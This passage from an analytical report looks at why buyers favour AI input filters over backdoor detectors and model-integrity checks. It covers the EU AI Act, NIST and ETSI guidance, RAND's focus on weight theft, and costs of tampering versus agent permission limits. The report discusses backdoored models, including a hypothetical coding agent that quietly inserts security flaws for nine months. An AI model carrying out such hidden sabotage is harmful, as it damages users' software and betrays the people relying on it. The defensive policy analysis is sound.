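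If half the products are good, the buyer will pay at most $55,000. Sellers of good products would lose money at that price, so they leave, and the buyer is then right to pay only $10,000. Those sellers can stay in business only if at least two-thirds of the products are good. The figures are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

Buyers can judge an input filter more easily than a tool that checks models. An engineer can try jailbreaks on a filter in an afternoon, and users complain when it blocks harmless requests. Buyers can also test file scanners with harmless test files, but few could assemble the collection of backdoored models needed to test a backdoor detector.

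Even an honest seller with a good detector would have trouble keeping customers. When tampering is rare, most alarms are false, and the customers' staff would soon stop investigating them.

Of all the explanations, this one best accounts for the gap between scanners and backdoor detectors. It fits how sellers describe their products, since they document their code scans in detail but are vague about trained behaviour. It also suggests a remedy. Semgrep calls for independent auditors who can examine a model's data and training, much as researchers and testers check ordinary software. Semgrep sells software security tools, so it would benefit from more attention to the problem, but its argument is sound. A neutral laboratory that published detection rates for each product would let sellers of better products charge more.

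### Law and standards

Companies often buy security products because a rule says they must. Payment card rules, for example, require many businesses to run software that detects changes to critical files and to compare the files at least weekly. That requirement has supported a market for file monitoring for years, but few rules for AI are as specific.

| Document | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
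| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resistance to attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, with measures against data and model poisoning "where appropriate" | Binding for high-risk systems, with later dates |
| NIST SP 800-218A (2024) | Hashes or signatures for models, and verification of acquired models, adapters and settings before use | Voluntary |
| ETSI TS 104 223 (2025) | Published hashes for the model components that a developer supplies to others | Voluntary |

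Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life. This includes, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. Providers have a lot of room to judge what is appropriate, and the article doesn't mention signatures, hashes or attestation. A company could present an input filter as part of its compliance, though it would be hard to argue that a filter alone deals with a poisoned component.

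Most of these duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) also says that the amended law will take full effect in 2028. A provider has little legal reason to buy an integrity product in 2026 to comply with Article 15, although one designing a system for sale in 2028 should be planning for compliance.

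NIST, the US standards agency, tells developers to protect weights from unauthorised modification as well as access, and tells companies that acquire a model to scan and test it before use. ETSI, a European standards body, says less about verification, but the published hashes it demands would give users something to compare a download with, which they often lack. Neither body's guidance is law, but a customer can write either into a contract.

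Few laws require input filters, yet they sell well, so the lack of specific rules is a weaker explanation for why fewer products check models than it seems. A rule could still create demand for a check whose benefits buyers can't see for themselves, as the payment card rules did.

### Theft before tampering

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that policymakers have focused on preventing model theft and neglected integrity. Their main evidence is RAND (2024), a report that defines five security levels for protecting a model's weights. They say no equivalent work sets out the threats to integrity, defines levels of protection and gives concrete advice for each.

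RAND did limit its report to "theft, copying, or mimicry" of the most advanced models' weights, but it says that protecting integrity plays an important role and leaves that work to others. It concentrated on theft because stolen weights give a thief the result of enormous spending on computing, data and research, and because protecting weights from theft is a manageable problem.

Some of RAND's assumptions also don't carry over to tampering. RAND expects the huge size of advanced models to make copying them easier to notice, but size doesn't help detect a small edit. It excludes open-weight models because there is no point in preventing people from copying public weights, but users of those models still need to know that the weights haven't been tampered with.

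Other measures help with both problems. Limiting access to the weights reduces the number of people who can change them, and background checks on employees help against either one. Following RAND's advice would make a developer's models harder to tamper with, even though RAND didn't give it for that purpose.

The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models has a similar emphasis. It asks developers for cybersecurity against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Unauthorised access could include tampering, but that commitment doesn't mention tampering by name. NIST's guidance, by contrast, gives modification and access equal weight. A fairer argument is that governments often mention integrity but haven't turned it into graded requirements that a company can buy products to meet.

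The imbalance may have a simpler economic cause. A developer whose model is stolen loses an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while tampering mostly hurts the people who use the model. Banerjee and Aarne accept that the embarrassment of tampering also gives developers a reason to act, but they doubt that the market will pay for the necessary research. They want the US government to organise attack exercises against AI developers, have NIST write voluntary frameworks, set up a centre for sharing information about threats, and fund research on detecting subverted models.

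They are concerned with the most advanced models and national security, so it doesn't follow that an ordinary company spends its money badly. Their argument also can't explain why filters are popular, since filters do as little against theft as against tampering.

### Signs of change

More companies are starting to hold model weights. Vercel found that about one in eight of its enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June 2026, though often on someone else's servers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) treats Vercel's gateway figures as strong evidence that developers' interest has turned into real use. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) warns that many organisations adopting these models are not addressing the risks.

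The type of work matters more than the number of tokens. Companies send cheap, high-volume tasks to open-weight models and keep much of their riskiest work on closed ones. In June, Anthropic's models accounted for at least 72% of spending through the gateway on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation. A backdoor could do the most damage in these uses. The customers can't inspect the weights, so a larger market for scanners wouldn't help them, but attestation by the host would help a great deal.

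Customers may also get protection without buying a new product. Gillin reports that NVIDIA bought Hugging Face in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. NVIDIA already signs the models in its own catalogue. If it made signing the default on Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models, it would do more for integrity than dozens of start-ups and leave them even less to sell. NVIDIA would then control the most popular hub as well as the chips and many of the tools, so customers would have good reason to keep their own record of hashes.

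The guidance to check a model's origin before testing it, which Markovic summarised in October, supports the same conclusion. So does the research on backdoors that Microsoft and CrowdStrike published in 2026, because both companies could add a detector to products their customers already have. Neither company has shown that such a detector works well enough to sell.

### Limits instead of checks

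Some security managers would say the market's current balance is about right. They would argue that a company should assume its model may misbehave for any reason and spend its money on limiting the damage, since the same limits also help against prompt injection and mistakes.

A rough calculation supports prioritizing limits on an agent over integrity checks on its model. Suppose that each year a company's agent has a 10% chance of causing serious harm through prompt injection, a 10% chance of doing so by mistake and a 0.5% chance because of tampering. If each incident costs $1 million, the expected loss is $205,000 a year. Limits that halved all three risks would save $102,500 a year, while a perfect integrity check would save $5,000.

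The conclusion depends on how much a tampering incident would cost. One altered model reaches everyone who uses it, and the damage can build up for months. If an incident would cost the company $20 million because every customer received the same flawed code, the perfect check would save $100,000. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an extreme case in which a coding agent used across the economy inserts security flaws for nine months, and companies then have to rewrite all the code it worked on.

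Limits are also much less useful when the answer itself causes the harm. A model that summarises intelligence reports or recommends medical treatment can mislead its readers without any special permissions. Banerjee and Aarne favour restricting and monitoring models that might have been subverted, but call this the least developed of the four defences they discuss. They also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's work, which would help when the main risk is a single model's answers.

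A company seldom has to choose between limits and the basic checks. Hashing every file at each load takes a few minutes of computing and some staff time, so it would be worth doing even at the $5,000 figure. Companies do have to choose when a measure is expensive and its results are uncertain, as with a commercial backdoor detector. For most companies that run agents, money spent on narrower permissions will do more good until someone shows how often those detectors are right.
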